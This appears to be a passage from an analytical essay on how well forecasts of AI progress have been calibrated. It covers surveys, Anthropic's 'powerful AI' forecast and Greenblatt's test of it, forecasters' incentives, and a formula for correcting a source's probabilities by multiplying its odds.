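For example, in 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor graded this false, and it scores 0.36. But an OpenAI model solved one just over eight months after the deadline, so McLau was much closer than the median researcher in the survey. Todd and Taylor can therefore both be right, because the boldest forecasters expected advances too early while most others expected them too late.

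The median respondent in the AI Digest survey was about right on several benchmarks for 2025, according to Epoch AI, so it is too strong to say that "almost everyone" underestimated progress. Experts have also erred in the other direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey in which 352 experts dated six milestones too early and six too late. The recent underestimates may mostly reflect an acceleration that few people expected. If progress slowed, forecasters with the same habits would start to overestimate it.

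The order of the groups also varies by question. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The median superforecaster said 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037.

Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for AI beating them on a forecasting benchmark, according to a summary that Good Judgment quotes and disputes. Their median was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that benchmark by July 2026. Matching is a lower standard than beating, but all three dates now look too late, especially those from experts and the public.

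### Test scores and practical effects

Most of Todd's large misses concern test scores and mathematics. Forecasters did better on everyday use. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Their success on the economy is weak evidence of skill, because it is nearly always safe to predict that the economy will carry on as usual for two years.

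Patel once observed that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI found that the 2025 survey results largely supported this, except perhaps on revenue. Forecasters' underestimates of progress on FrontierMath are therefore a good reason to raise a forecast about another mathematics test, but a much weaker reason to raise one about office work.

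### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Company leaders' forecasts are much bolder than the panels'. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Anthropic made the most specific official forecast, writing in a web post about its March 2025 recommendations to the White House that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027."

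Anthropic described systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use any digital interface that a person can. They would also work on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks without help, and be able to interact with the physical world.

The probability is less clear. In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", a weaker claim that allows all of 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt compared the company's statements and thought some sounded like more than 50% and others like perhaps 25%. Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant about 50%, and personally gave 6%.

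Greenblatt also proposed a test of the forecast. Powerful AI should be able to do all or nearly all AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed.

Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 and estimated what would have to happen inside an AI company before then, so that people could check the prediction earlier.

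| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all of the work | Almost anything |
| Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026 | 1.75 times | Nearly a day |

Greenblatt was doubtful mainly because METR's trend pointed to a 16-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, far short of what automated engineering would require. Tasks inside a company are also messier than METR's. A breakthrough large enough to break the trend seemed to come about once a decade. Greenblatt also thought that even if AI made engineers ten times as productive, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster.

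#### Where it stands

The forecast has almost seven months left under Greenblatt's test, but it is well behind schedule. In August, Claude models led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, far short of nearly all of it. METR had access to internal data when it estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, so a hidden system that already does everything seems unlikely. The leading models also have not met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

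Part of Greenblatt's timeline has held up. By October or November, AI was supposed to be able to finish most huge software projects that were easy to check, and agents can now often do this. In mathematics, Anthropic's comparison of AI with Nobel Prize winners no longer seems far-fetched. Greenblatt underestimated progress in 2026, but has so far been right that Anthropic's bolder forecast would fail.

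The company's date seems to have moved. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws (the steady gains from more computing power) held for "only a year or two longer", which points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In September, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted him on what a slowdown could achieve "before models reach critical levels of capability", so he still thought those levels were in the future.

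### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Anthropic's staff see results that nobody else does, as OpenAI's researchers did with reasoning models in 2023, but they also have reasons to promise a lot. A reader of Todd's earlier article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, argued that such incentives make a chief executive's forecast weak evidence. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Karpathy complained in October 2025 that the need to raise money had pushed AI leaders into unrealistic promises. Influencing policy is another motive. Anthropic put the weaker version of its forecast in a document urging the government to prepare "ambitious policy responses", and an early date strengthens that case.

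In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and both Taylor and Greenblatt count that as a miss. By June 2026 Amodei was saying that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies, which suggests he was right about the direction but too early on the date. Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic did better. He predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and METR's central estimate passed eight hours in February, though only at 50% reliability.

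OpenAI seems to have been too cautious. In a 2025 statement that Taylor quotes, it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The Navier–Stokes proof came more than a year before 2028. Commercial interest evidently doesn't raise every forecast, and OpenAI's inside knowledge did not prevent a large error.

A company's forecast should change a reader's mind less if the company would probably have made it anyway. In a made-up example, a company's leaders publicly predict a breakthrough 90% of the time when one is near and 60% of the time when one isn't. Their prediction multiplies the odds by 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), which would raise Greenblatt's 6% to just under 9%. If they made such predictions only 10% of the time when no breakthrough was near, the same prediction would raise the 6% to about 36%.

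Inside knowledge should help most in forecasting a company's own products over the next few months, and less in forecasting progress on problems that nobody has solved, since unpublished results can't show how much work remains. An official forecast also may not reflect what the staff think. Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic, Amodei and Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI so soon.

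### Two sceptics and a change of mind

Gary Marcus was clearly right when he predicted in 2025 that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his wager with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor graded this correct, finding that AI could perhaps do one of them. Marcus was clearly wrong about mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted major progress in the field, which Marcus called "pure fantasy", according to Todd. The Navier–Stokes proof came 14 months after Schmidt's forecast.

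Ed Zitron, another critic of the industry, made a forecast that is harder to grade. In October 2025, Understanding AI reported that Zitron expected OpenAI to collapse in the next few years. The company is still operating, but there is plenty of time left for the forecast to come true.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel changed position in November and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

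By Patel's own distinction, this is better evidence that models are impressive than that they are useful. A more direct test of usefulness would be Patel's 2025 forecast, which gave 2028 as the median date for AI to handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. Patel's new view also shouldn't count as independent support for forecasters who changed their minds because of the same proofs.

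### Doubling the odds

Suppose a source has a long record, and the events it forecast happened at twice the odds it gave them. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. Doubling gives 6 to 7, and 6 ÷ 13 is about 46%. In general, if p is the published probability and k is the correction factor,

corrected probability = kp ÷ (1 − p + kp)

| Published | If events happened at twice the stated odds | If they happened at half the stated odds |
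|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 30% | 46% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 89% | 67% |
| 95% | 97% | 90% |

Doubling the odds never takes a probability past 100%, whereas doubling a probability of 60% would give 120%. A reader can find k by grouping the source's past forecasts by stated probability and, in each group, dividing the odds at which the events happened by the stated odds. If 46% of its 30% forecasts came true, k is about 2.

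The direction of the correction depends on how the question is worded. If a source underestimates progress, a reader should raise its probability that agents will manage a task by June, but lower its probability that they won't.

A single k can't correct overconfidence. If events given 80% happen 60% of the time and events given 20% happen 40% of the time, the high numbers should come down and the low ones should go up.

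#### When the record is too short or too selective

Suppose a source gave ten events a 30% chance each and five happened. The formula gives a k of 2.3, but even if the source were perfectly calibrated, five or more events would happen about 15% of the time. The data are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%, which corresponds to a k from about 0.5 to 10.

A cautious reader can add imaginary forecasts to the record, much as Laplace's rule does. Adding 20 forecasts at 30%, six of which came true, brings the total to 11 out of 30, so the corrected figure is 37% instead of 50%. The choice of 20 depends on how much the reader trusts the source before looking at its record, and a reader who trusts it less would add fewer.

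A selective record can't yield a correction factor. For the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the published comparison lists only the probabilities that each group gave to outcomes that happened, so the formula would give an infinite k.

#### When the milestone is of another kind

Forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still be biased on a particular subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The researchers found that forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

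The wager on the transformer shows that a correction based on one kind of milestone can make a forecast about another less accurate. In August 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 56% chance that a transformer-like model would still lead at the start of 2027. A reader who had noticed that forecasters underestimate change in AI might have halved those odds, lowering the probability to 39%. With less than four weeks to go, the transformer looks almost certain to keep its lead, so the correction would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

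#### When the forecaster has already adjusted

Todd reports having corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and making more accurate forecasts afterwards. If a forecaster who would once have said 30% has already moved to 46%, a reader who doubles the odds again gets 63%. It's therefore important to check when the forecast was made and whether the record used to correct it is older than the forecast.

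An adjustment can still be too small, and only later results can show whether it was. According to Epoch AI, Cotra came third among the 421 people in the 2025 AI Digest survey. In January 2026, Cotra allowed for faster growth when forecasting time horizons, but by March considered that forecast far too low.

### What to look for in a published percentage

The first step is to find the exact event being forecast. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Taylor quotes, gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people, at lower cost, in the "power-weighted majority of human jobs". That definition is much more informative than "AGI" alone, and comparing the 75% with a forecast that used another definition would be a mistake.

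A forecast should give both a date and a probability. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, reports a prediction of "quite scary" capabilities within six months to a year. The prediction has a rough deadline but no probability, and people could disagree about which capabilities count as scary.

A settling rule specifies what evidence counts and who decides. Critch's definition lacks one, because somebody would have to judge how much power each job carries. Tamay Besiroglu's five-year bet with Daniel Litt is easier to settle. It is about AI-written number theory papers and uses the same journal standard and cost limit as Ren and Khoja's forecast.

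Accepting a bet implies only a minimum probability. Besiroglu got odds of 3 to 1, so the bet was worth taking at any probability above 25%, and Besiroglu may have thought the chance was higher than that. Ren and Khoja gave 85% to a very similar event.

The final step is to check the forecaster's record on similar questions, with the original wording and all the failures. Even an honest list of highlights is no substitute. Todd and Taylor both graded forecasts about 2025, and a reader who saw only one of their lists would have corrected the next forecast in the wrong direction about half the time.
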